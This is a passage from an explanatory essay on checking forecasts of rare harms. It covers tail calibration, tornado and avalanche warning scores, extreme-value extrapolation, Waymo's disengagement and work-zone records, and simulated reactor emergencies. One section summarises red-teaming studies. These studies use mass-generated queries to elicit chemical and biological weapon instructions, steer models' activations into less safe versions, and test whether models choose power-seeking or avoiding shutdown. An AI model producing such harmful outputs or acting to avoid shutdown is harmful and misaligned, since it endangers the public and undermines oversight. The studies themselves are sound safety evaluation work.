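P(Y > t + x) = P(Y > t) × P(Y > t + x, given that Y > t).

The first factor concerns occurrence, or how often the outcome exceeds the threshold t. To check it, an analyst divides the number of exceedances by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. The ratio should be close to 1, and a higher value means the probabilities were too low.

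The other factor concerns severity, or how far the outcome goes once it has passed the threshold. For each exceedance y, the analyst calculates

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the share of the forecast's probability above t that lies between t and y. These values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If far more than a tenth of them are above 0.9, the outcomes went further than the forecasts allowed for, so the forecast tail was too light.

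Strictly, a forecast is tail calibrated if both conditions hold in the limit, as the threshold t approaches the highest possible outcome. No record extends that far, so in practice the analyst has to choose a threshold high enough to represent the tail but low enough that sufficient cases exceed it, because the severity check uses only those cases. For example, testing severity forecasts above a reactor's bursting pressure would require data from multiple reactors that had burst.

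Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day rain forecasts from 112 stations in central Europe. They compared two ways of correcting a weather model's output. One assumed a logistic distribution, and the other assumed a generalized extreme value distribution, which allows for heavier tails. The logistic version was about 1% more accurate by the usual overall score, but it was badly miscalibrated in the tail and underestimated the chance of extreme rain.

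The other version did much better, but it failed the severity test at 5 mm of rain, where the data were plentiful. It passed comfortably at 15 mm, a level that only about one measurement in 200 exceeds. That still left about 400 cases, whereas an operator of a single reactor is unlikely to have even four.

Training can improve tail calibration, but it may harm the rest of the forecast. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) trained models to forecast wind speeds at 124 British weather stations. None of the three model types they tried was calibrated for winds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the strongest 2.5%, and more flexible models did not solve the problem. Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration when training the simplest type cut the tail error on later data by 65%, but raised the overall calibration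 error by 187%. Using a threshold-weighted score instead cut the tail error by 45% and raised the overall calibration error by only 14%.

A reactor's owners might gladly accept less accurate forecasts of ordinary conditions in exchange for better forecasts of extreme ones, because the controller's only irreversible decision depends on the extremes. But the training, like the test, needs data on events that exceed the threshold, and it improves forecasts only around the threshold that the data reach.

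### Warnings of tornadoes and avalanches

Many forecasts of rare harm are a simple yes or no, such as a decision to close a mountain road. In *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, Ebert and Milne (2022) trace the difficulty of scoring such forecasts to 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army published three months of tornado predictions.

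| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley predicted a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley predicted none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, but critics soon pointed out that never predicting a tornado would have been right 98.2%. Finley still clearly had some skill, since his hundred tornado predictions caught 28 tornadoes, and a hundred made at random would have caught about two.

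Ebert and Milne argue that a score for rare and severe events should meet three conditions. It should give no credit for successes that chance would produce. It should take the events as given and judge the predictions against them, not the other way round. And it should penalise a miss more than a false alarm. Of the scores in the literature, they find that only the Peirce skill score, also from 1884, meets all three. It is the share of events that the forecaster predicted, minus the share of non-events for which the forecaster also predicted an event. For Finley this gives

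28/51 − 72/2,752 ≈ 0.52.

Someone who never predicts a tornado scores 0, and so does someone who always predicts one, so the score does not reward constant alarm. An error counts for more when the outcome the forecaster failed to predict is rarer. Each of Finley's misses lowered his score by 1/51 and each false alarm lowered it by 1/2,752, so a miss counted about 54 times as much.

However, an event's rarity is a poor substitute for the actual costs of errors. In the reactor example, a miss costs 4,950 million more than a quench would have, and a false alarm wastes 50 million, a ratio of 99 to 1. The Peirce score weights the two errors by the same ratio if exactly 1% of emergencies would end in an explosion. If the quench cost 500 million instead, the cost ratio would drop to 9 to 1, but the score would not change. An operator who can estimate the cost of both errors does better to grade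 warnings by the resulting losses. The Peirce score is more useful to a public service whose users have very different costs.

The choice of score affects real warnings. One method of avalanche forecasting finds the past days most similar to today and predicts an avalanche if at least k of them had one. The Peirce score is highest at k = 2 on Swiss data and k = 3 on Scottish data. The Heidke score, which treats misses and false alarms alike, is highest at k = 3 and k = 5 respectively, so using it means fewer warnings and more missed avalanches. Never warning would give the highest share of correct forecasts on the Swiss data. At every value of k, at least 70% of the Swiss warnings were false alarms.

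Ebert and Milne also describe a "scope problem". A forecast for a large region is easier to check, because the event is less rare there, but it gives people on any one slope little information. A company with a hundred reactors would have the same problem. If each plant had five emergencies a year and no controller ever quenched, the yearly chance of at least one explosion across the company would be 98.2% at a true risk of 0.8% per emergency and above 99.99% at 2%. A yearly forecast that some reactor will explode would then nearly always come true, but it would not help any controller decide whether to quench.

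### Extrapolating from milder events

Scoring forecasts of rare events, or checking their calibration, requires data on the rare events themselves. Extreme-value theory is a branch of statistics that can be used to extrapolate to such events from milder ones. Hydrologists use it to estimate the risk of rainfall heavier than any on record, and traffic researchers use it to estimate crash rates from near-collisions.

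A standard version is the peaks-over-threshold method. The analyst chooses a high threshold, keeps only the readings above it, and studies by how much they exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow one formula, the generalized Pareto distribution. The probability that an excess is greater than x is

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess. The shape ξ determines how quickly the probability falls at higher levels. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and the probability falls like a power of x. If ξ is zero, the probability falls exponentially, as e^(−x/σ). If ξ is negative, no reading can exceed the threshold by more than σ/|ξ|.

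Suppose a plant records the peak pressure of every batch, 1% of the readings exceed the threshold, and the scale is 1. The reactor bursts at 10 units above the threshold.

- With a shape of 0.2, the chance that an excess reaches 10 is 3⁻⁵, or 1 in 243. For any one reading, that makes about 1 in 24,000.
- With a shape of 0, it is e⁻¹⁰, which makes about 1 in 2.2 million readings.
- With a shape of −0.1, the maximum lies exactly 10 above the threshold, so the chance of exceeding it is zero.

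The three shapes give very different estimates at the bursting pressure, but they look similar in the data. If the plant has 5,000 readings, about fifty exceed the threshold. The table shows how many of those fifty to expect at higher pressures.

| Shape | More than 2 above the threshold | More than 5 above | Chance per reading of passing 10 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.3 | 1.6 | 1 in 24,000 |
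| 0 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| −0.1 | 5.4 | 0.05 | 0 |

Seven readings more than 2 above the threshold would be compatible with any of the three shapes, and a lack of readings above 5 would be weak evidence against the heaviest tail. By the usual large-sample formula, an estimate of the shape ξ from k exceedances has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k. For fifty exceedances and a shape near zero, that is 0.14, so the 95% margin is ±0.28, which covers all three shapes. By the same standards as in the test with 490 emergencies, telling a shape of 0.2 from 0 takes about 180 exceedances (18,000 readings), and telling −0.1 from 0 takes about 580 (58,000 readings).

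Averaging over the shapes does not remove the problem. An analyst who gives each of the three shapes equal weight gets a chance of about 1 in 72,000, but 99% of that comes from the shape of 0.2, so the result depends almost entirely on how likely the analyst thinks the heaviest tail is.

The method can still save time. Suppose the reactor runs ten batches a day, about 36 a year pass the threshold, and five of those develop into emergencies. Without the quench, there would be an explosion every ten years if 2% of emergencies ended in one, and every 25 years if 0.8% did. With the same scale and bursting pressure as before, these rates correspond to shapes of about 0.165 and 0.106. Distinguishing them takes roughly 1,500 exceedances, which the plant would collect in about forty years instead of a century. Most of the evidence would come from pressure peaks that harmed nobody.

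The forty-year figure assumes that every peak reaches its full height. A quench cuts off the highest peaks, which are the most informative about the shape, so the analyst knows only that the pressure would have reached at least the level recorded. The calculation also assumes that the plant does not change in the meantime and that batches are independent.

A more serious assumption is that the same process produces both moderate and extreme peaks. The generalized Pareto formula is exact only in the limit of ever higher thresholds, and the theorem behind it does not specify how high the threshold must be for a good approximation. A second chemical reaction might start at 8 units above the threshold, and no number of readings below 8 would show it. A rare cause can also be absent from the readings. If one batch in 10,000 contains a contaminated ingredient that makes far higher pressures possible,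 there is a 61% chance that 5,000 readings include no such batch. The fitted curve could then describe normal batches well but not the risk of an explosion. The extrapolation therefore needs support from outside the readings, such as knowledge of the chemistry.

### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

Language models suit this method better than reactors do, because a developer can run the same query thousands of times without harming anyone. Developers also need the method, because a model that behaves well on a thousand test queries may receive billions after release.

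Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict from a small set of queries how bad the worst query in a much larger set would be. For each query, they measured the probability p that the model's answer shows a certain unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. They converted p into a score, −log(−log p), and assumed that the highest scores have an exponential tail (a shape parameter of zero). If so, each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the expected top score by the same amount. They fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the small set and extended it.

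In an invented example, one query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least 0.06%, which is a score of −2, and one in a thousand has a probability of at least 6.6%, a score of −1. The line then gives a score of 0, or a probability of 37%, for the top query in 10,000, and a score of 1, or 69%, for the top query in 100,000. A behaviour that rarely appears in the test would therefore be common for the worst query after release.

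In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to obtain instructions for making it. They extrapolated from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method's forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extrapolation. This difference is important because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

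To save computation, these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each substance. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, sampled whole answers and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The forecasts in that test were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average, and they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

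Jones and colleagues also tested the method on misaligned actions. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model for a job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test set had pushed the probability above 50%, the error rose to 14 points, against 18 for the simpler method.

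Forecasts with an average error of a factor of 50 would be too inaccurate for the reactor decision, where a factor of 2.5 separates the right choice from the wrong one. They are more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a risk will grow from negligible to serious. All the held-out queries came from the same source as the test queries, and the method assumes that queries after release will too. The researchers acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may put it to new uses. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts over increases of up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, while a release may involve an increase of six or more.

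In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) mainly study how much computation it takes to measure small probabilities. They put 313 openly harmful requests to five open-weight models that had safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied harmfully at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

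Ten thousand answers per request is a lot, so they used importance sampling, a technique that engineers also use for rare failures in simulators. They altered the model's internal activations to make a less safe version of it, which gives harmful answers much more often. They then corrected for the alteration by weighting each answer according to how likely the original model was to give it. The estimate from k answers is

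(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ),

where p and q are the probabilities of the answer xᵢ under the original and the altered model, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if another model judges the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 500 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/500.

Angell and colleagues checked these estimates against direct sampling of 10,000 answers. The two generally agreed, although the new method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This comparison can check only probabilities large enough for direct sampling to detect. For one request, the method put the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 at 5 in a trillion. By the rule of three, 10,000 harmless answers show only that the chance is below about 3 in 10,000, so they cannot confirm the much smaller estimate. The estimates also reflect the mistakes of the model that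 judges the answers.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but for one rewording it was 19%. A precise estimate for one query may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when the next user asks the same thing in different words.

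They predicted the risk for unseen queries by estimating how the probabilities of harm are distributed in 30% of the 7,725 rewordings. If a share s of queries has a probability of harm above some level, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The predictions matched the remaining 70% well. But since they divided the rewordings at random, nearly every original request must have had versions in both parts. The test therefore shows that the method can handle new wordings of familiar questions, but not how well it handles new questions. The held-out part was also only about twice as large as the part used for estimation, so they extrapolated much less far than Jones and colleagues did.

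Both studies estimate how often a model produces a harmful output, which is a fact about the model. If a language model controlled the quench, its developers could replay the sensor readings from a past emergency 10,000 times and measure how often the model injects. They could not learn from the replays whether the reactor would have exploded.

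## What do disengagement and near-miss reports from self-driving cars show?

Deaths and explosions are too rare to count quickly, so safety engineers also count lesser events that happen more often. Self-driving cars have produced large public records of disengagements and near misses. A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving during a test, whether the system or the driver starts it. A near miss is an event that nearly caused harm. Equivalent events in a reactor include an operator overriding the controller, or a rise in pressure that the cooling system brings down in time. Checking a harm forecast against such records requires knowing how often events of that kind lead to harm.

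### What California counted

For more than a decade, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required every company testing self-driving cars on the state's roads to report its disengagements each year. The regulation covered cases in which the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take control immediately. But the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the rules that replaced this regulation in 2026 describes it as covering any deactivation of the automated mode, including routine and precautionary ones.

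The two readings give very different counts. Google, whose project later became Waymo, reported 341 disengagements over about 424,000 miles in its first report, covering September 2014 to November 2015. Its drivers switched off the automated mode many thousands of times a year, but Google left out the vast majority because it considered them routine. A company with identical cars and a broader reading of the rule would have reported a far higher rate.

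Route choice matters as much. Suppose a company's cars disengage once per 20,000 miles in the suburbs and once per 1,000 miles downtown. If it drives half its miles in each, it reports one disengagement per 1,900 miles. If it moves to 90% suburban driving with the same software, it reports one per 6,900 miles.

Companies also control when their drivers intervene. A cautious driver who takes over whenever a cyclist wobbles will record more disengagements than one who waits to see what the car does. Zhao and colleagues say that treating disengagements per mile as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous, partly because it rewards companies for lowering the rate instead of improving the car. They add that as the software improves, drivers probably trust it more and pay less attention, which makes them slower to take over when they should. A falling rate could therefore come from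 better cars or from less watchful drivers.

### What would have happened without the takeover?

A takeover hides its own result, just as a quench does, so developers try to reconstruct the missing outcome by simulation.

The developers start from the sensor data recorded at the moment of the takeover and simulate what the driving software would have done if the driver had not intervened. At first, the simulated car stays close to the real car's position, so the recorded movements of other road users still apply. Then the two paths diverge. If the simulated car keeps going where the real one stopped, a van behind it would also have moved differently, so the developers need a model of how the van's driver would have reacted. They then check whether the simulated vehicles collide and estimate how severe the impact would have been.

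Google applied this method to the 69 disengagements in its first report that drivers initiated for safety reasons, and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them. Waymo's later and fuller account, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), lists 47 collisions, including minor contacts, from 6.1 million miles of driving with test drivers in and around Phoenix and 65,000 miles without anyone at the wheel. Of these collisions, 18 occurred on the road and 29 in simulations of what would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

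More than half of that collision record therefore depends on a model of how other people react. If a following driver at 15 metres per second brakes half a second later than the model assumes, the car travels another 7.5 metres before braking, enough to turn a simulated escape into a simulated crash. Simulation is still better than counting takeovers, because it separates the 13 that probably prevented a collision from the 56 that probably did not.

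### Fitting a trend to Waymo's disengagements

Disengagements are common enough to be studied with the reliability-growth models that Butler and Finelli examined for aircraft software. These models extrapolate from a program's falling failure rate. Zhao and colleagues fitted them to 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's California reports. After each disengagement, the models predicted the distance that the car had an even chance of covering before the next one. The reports gave only monthly totals, so the researchers scattered each month's disengagements at random over that month's miles and repeated the exercise to check whether the random placement affected the results.

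The models disagreed, and no one could tell from their assumptions which to believe, so Zhao and colleagues checked how well calibrated the models were. For each past prediction, they noted the probability the model had given to the car driving no farther than it actually did before the next disengagement. For a calibrated model, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After the researchers corrected each model for its past bias, most gave similar predictions, with a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

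These conditions are ideal for a harm forecast, because it can be checked and corrected against hundreds of outcomes. Yet Zhao and colleagues reject using the method to decide whether a car is safe enough. Waymo kept changing the software, and the prediction that matters is for the newest version. If the latest update makes the car much worse, the models will keep predicting from the old trend until the next failure. Zhao and colleagues recommend the method for planning tests, where a wrong prediction does little harm.

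The forecast is also about takeovers rather than deaths. If disengagements occur at a steady rate, a median of 7,500 miles between them means an average of about 10,800. American drivers in 2013 had one death per 92 million miles, so the cars would match that rate if about one disengagement in 8,500 would have been fatal without the takeover. Even if a perfect simulator found no deaths among all 528 cases, the rule of three would show only that fewer than one disengagement in 176 would have been fatal.

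### The rules of April 2026

On April 28, 2026, California adopted rules that ended disengagement reporting. Companies now report system failures, immobilizations and hard braking, and give more detail on collisions and the miles they drive (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. During tests, companies have to report a system failure only if the test driver takes over in response. Immobilizations involve cars without a driver and include cases in which a person has to drive the car away or help it remotely.

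The California DMV explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed safety-critical failures with operational decisions and conservative driving. Stakeholders had asked for a narrower category, arguing that the old one could burden companies with reporting routine events. Although they had an interest in reporting less, the old counts were very hard to compare. But the new category leaves more to the company's judgment. When a driver takes over because the car is drifting towards a kerb, the company has to decide whether the system malfunctioned or the driver was being careful.

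The new counts create their own incentives. Stopping is a sensible fallback when a car's software is uncertain, but each such stop may count as an immobilization, so a company can reduce the count by making its cars more likely to keep driving. Hard braking is also ambiguous, because the car may have avoided a child, detected a truck too late or braked for a plastic bag.

A driverless car that fails to recognise a hazard and drives past it may not appear under any of the three headings, because it has no test driver to take over and does not get stuck or brake. The rules offer other ways to catch such cases. For example, police can now send the company a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation.

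Companies testing ordinary self-driving cars must also drive at least 50,000 miles in each phase before moving to the next. By Waymo's benchmark for its own cities, human drivers are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet with the same crash rate would have an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The mileage requirement is therefore a check for gross faults, and the evidence for safety has to come mainly from the "safety case", a structured argument that companies must also prepare.

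### How close is a near miss?

Traffic researchers have tried to replace a driver's judgment with physical measurements. The most common is time to collision, the time left before two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. For one vehicle following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 30 metres behind a truck and travelling 10 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 3 seconds.

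A short time to collision does not always indicate serious danger, so researchers also calculate how hard the rear driver would have to brake to avoid a crash. The required deceleration is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap.

| Situation | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Braking required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1.5 m | 1 m/s | 1.5 s | 0.3 m/s² |
| Freeway | 30 m | 20 m/s | 1.5 s | 6.7 m/s² |

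The parking driver needs to brake only lightly, while the freeway driver needs most of the braking force that tyres can provide on a dry road. A third measure, post-encroachment time, suits crossing traffic. It is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a cyclist leaves a spot in a junction 0.8 seconds before a car reaches it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds.

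All of these measures miss some dangerous situations. A car travelling two metres behind a truck at exactly the same speed has an infinite time to collision, although the slightest braking by the truck would cause a crash. A car driving at speed through a closed lane also has an infinite time to collision if nothing is in its path.

### From near misses to crash rates

Time measures suit the extreme-value methods of the previous section because a crash corresponds to a value of zero. Analysts collect the closest encounters at a junction, fit a curve to them and calculate how often the time gap would reach zero. Because this calculation uses no crash data, they can check the result against past crashes.

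In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) measured post-encroachment times at 12 signal-controlled intersections and used them to estimate the number of right-angle collisions. At 7 of the intersections, the estimate fell within the 95% range implied by the historical crash count. Exact estimates would have fallen within that range at about 11. The researchers observed each site only briefly, so their estimates varied widely. They calculated that three to six weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as four years of crash records.

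That would be an enormous saving, but a precise estimate can still be inaccurate. Observing for longer narrows the spread of the estimate but doesn't correct an error in the shape of the curve or the choice of measure. In *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation and Implications for Autonomous Vehicles*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) applied extreme-value theory to near-collisions and found that the choice of measure fundamentally affects what one can infer from the data.

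Most of this experience comes from human drivers, whose errors are often a matter of degree. A driver who usually looks up in time will sometimes look up a little late and occasionally much too late, so near misses range in severity all the way up to crashes. Software can also fail by degrees, for example by predicting another car's path slightly wrongly. But it can also keep a perfect distance from every object it detects and then hit one it fails to detect. Its record would then contain hardly any near misses before the crash, and an extreme-value model fitted to that record would give a reassuringly low estimate of crash risk.

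### Do near misses and crashes have the same causes?

The probability of a crash is the probability of a near miss or worse, multiplied by the probability that such an event ends in a crash. Counting near misses measures the first probability, so it works as a guide to crashes only if the second stays roughly constant.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 near misses a year. In 990 of them, a car followed another too closely, and one such event in 10,000 would be fatal. In the other ten, a car entered a closed lane, and one such event in 100 would be fatal. On average, following too closely leads to 0.099 deaths a year, and entering closed lanes leads to 0.1. An update that prevents 90% of the events where a car follows too closely would reduce near misses by 89% but deaths by only 45%.

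The largest early test came from the 100-Car Study, which used cameras and sensors in a hundred cars to record about two million miles of ordinary American driving. *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) compared the study's 69 crashes with its 761 near-crashes. It found no evidence that their causes differed, and drivers with more near-crashes also tended to have more crashes. Adding near-crashes to the analysis made estimates of risk factors more precise but consistently understated how dangerous risky behaviour was.

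However, most of those 69 crashes were minor, so the study shows much less about fatal crashes. Ronald Knipling, a truck safety specialist, objected to such inferences in *Naturalistic Driving Events: No Harm, No Foul, No Validity* (2015), arguing that the mix of events in these studies does not represent the crashes that injure people. Both positions fit the data, because near-crashes can be a good guide to minor crashes but a poor one to severe crashes.

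Industrial safety engineers have argued about the same question since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, an insurance company employee, published his accident ratios. He wrote that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many companies took this to mean that preventing small accidents would prevent a proportional share of the large ones.

Fred Manuele disputes that in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Heinrich's original records no longer exist, so nobody can check the ratios. Manuele also points out that small injury claims in the United States had been falling much faster than large ones, whereas a stable ratio would have made them fall together. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied injury records from more than 25,000 workplaces and found that sites where less serious incidents were more frequent were more likely to have a death later. Their result supports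 using minor incidents to identify dangerous workplaces, but it does not establish that preventing minor incidents, whatever their kind, prevents deaths, because a badly run site may have both many minor cuts and poor control of explosive gas.

The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, shows how far the rate of minor accidents can diverge from the risk of a major one. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its refining processes were safe. Accidents such as slips and falls have little to do with the pressure in a refinery tower. The owners of the hypothetical reactor should likewise count near misses by mechanism, and treat a fall in the total as evidence of improvement only for the mechanisms whose counts fell.

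### When a near miss reassures

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss that has the same cause as a disaster. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to assess the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager's decisions were always the same, but the mission either succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants judged the manager about as favourably after a lucky escape as after a success, and more favourably than after a failure.

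In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who learned that the rover had come through similar conditions undamaged were more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this to people feeling less danger, even when they know the odds.

An emergency that ends harmlessly gives only a little information about the risk. After ten such emergencies at the reactor, the odds that the true probability of explosion is 2% rather than 0.8% have fallen by only 11%, although an operator who has lived through all ten may feel certain that the controller's forecasts are too high.

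In later work with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that people become more careful after a near miss described as a disaster that almost happened, and less careful after one described as a disaster that people avoided. "Three cars drove into a work zone and nobody was hurt" can be read either way. Waymo and its California regulator had to interpret such an event in November 2026.

### Waymo's record on city streets

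Waymo runs the largest American robotaxi service. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, or about three crashes instead of 58. There were also 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

The difference is far too large to be luck, even with only three observed crashes. The 95% range for the expected number of crashes is about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99% if the human benchmark is right.

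The benchmark has several limits, which Waymo mostly acknowledges. It excludes freeways, where Waymo had driven too little for a statistical comparison. It adjusts for where in each city the cars drive, but not for the time of day. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on traffic as it is, and that no one has reliable figures for the miles driven by sober drivers.

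A robotaxi without passengers has nobody inside to injure, which can also lower Waymo's injury rate. Waymo says that crashes in which an airbag inflated, a measure that does not depend on passengers, fell by 82% as well. The human figures for serious injuries leave out crashes that nobody reported to the police, which probably makes the comparison slightly unfair to Waymo.

Two limits matter more for a harm forecast. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles for a significant result. Its total is still just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated even a fleet with no deaths would need. The company also pools all versions of its software, since splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. The 95% is therefore an average over years of different software, on roads of one type.

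### The freeway work zones

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, lists 13 Waymo cars that mistakenly entered freeway construction zones in two months. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes.

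According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second is the kind of decision error that concerns the reactor's owners, because the car may enter the closed lane to avoid something it wrongly treats as worse.

Waymo took its cars off freeways again on May 19, and on June 8 it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles for a software update. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on June 25.

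The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, from a later recall filing, that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents with closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. The DMV issued its order after three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates that event to November 5, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places it in the previous week, which fits November 9.

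The date matters because Waymo changed its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). If the later date is right, the cars entered the work zone three days after that update, and after the earlier fixes in April and June.

In a separate incident that week, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways starting November 11. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment.

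Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. It stressed in its reply that the entries on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and said it was working with the state to resume service, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). On November 19 it filed a second recall for closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. The company described the circumstances as unusual and was still developing a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It had not announced one by the end of November.

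### Why both records can be true

The two records describe different roads and different events.

| | Injury record | Work-zone record |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | City streets | Freeways |
| Period | Through June 2026 | April to November 2026 |
| What it counts | Crashes with a serious injury or death | Cars entering closed lanes |
| Number | About 3, against 58 at the human rate | At least 24 |
| Human benchmark | Yes | No |

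Even a serious danger in work zones would hardly affect the average. If each of the 24 entries had a 5% chance of seriously injuring someone, that would add 1.2 expected crashes to the three observed, and the overall reduction would fall from 95% to about 93%. A mistake in a small group of forecasts likewise has little effect on the expected calibration error.

The absence of injuries is weak evidence that the entries were safe. The eleven entries in the November recall involved no collisions, but that is compatible at the 95% level with a collision probability as high as 24% per entry. That bound assumes the entries were independent, which they were not, since at least fifteen of the 24 entries happened on three days. Cars running the same software can misread a row of cones and enter the same lane one after another, whereas human drivers usually make this mistake one at a time.

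Human drivers also enter closed lanes, and without knowing their rate, nobody can tell from 24 work-zone entries whether Waymo's cars do it more often. But the case for the DMV's order does not need that comparison, because the hazard was specific, had returned after several attempts to fix it, and put workers on foot at risk. Barring the cars from freeways removed the hazard and kept the city service, which has a good record, in operation. The order is also easy to reverse, and the DMV will lift it once Waymo shows that its corrections work.

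A similar problem has appeared with school buses. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November into whether an earlier update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

Waymo can test its next correction much faster than the reactor's owners could test theirs, because an entry into a closed lane counts as a failure even when it harms nobody. By the rule of three, 30,000 closures without an entry would show that the cars enter fewer than one in 10,000. The closures would have to vary in signs, cones, lighting and traffic as much as those the cars will meet later. Waymo can build them on a test track or generate them in a simulator, without waiting for road crews or putting workers at risk.

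## What can simulated emergencies establish?

The reactor's owners would wait about a century for 490 real emergencies, but a computer can simulate that many in an afternoon without hurting anyone. The results are evidence about the real reactor only to the extent that the simulator resembles it. The resemblance tends to be weakest in emergencies, because engineers have so few real ones to base the simulation on.

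### Two numbers for every situation

A system's overall failure rate is a sum over the situations it can meet:

P(failure) = Σ P(situation) × P(failure, given that situation).

Suppose, as before, that without the quench, 5% of the reactor's emergencies that start with a failed cooling pump end in an explosion, as do 0.5% of those that start with a contaminated ingredient. If a third of emergencies start with a failed pump and the rest with a contaminated ingredient, the overall explosion rate is 1/3 × 5% + 2/3 × 0.5% = 2%. A simulator can be wrong about either the 5% or the 0.5%.

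| | Emergencies that start with a failed pump | Explosions after a failed pump | Overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 3 | 5% | 2% |
| Simulator with too few pump failures | 1 in 15 | 5% | 0.8% |
| Simulator with too mild a reaction | 1 in 3 | 1.4% | 0.8% |

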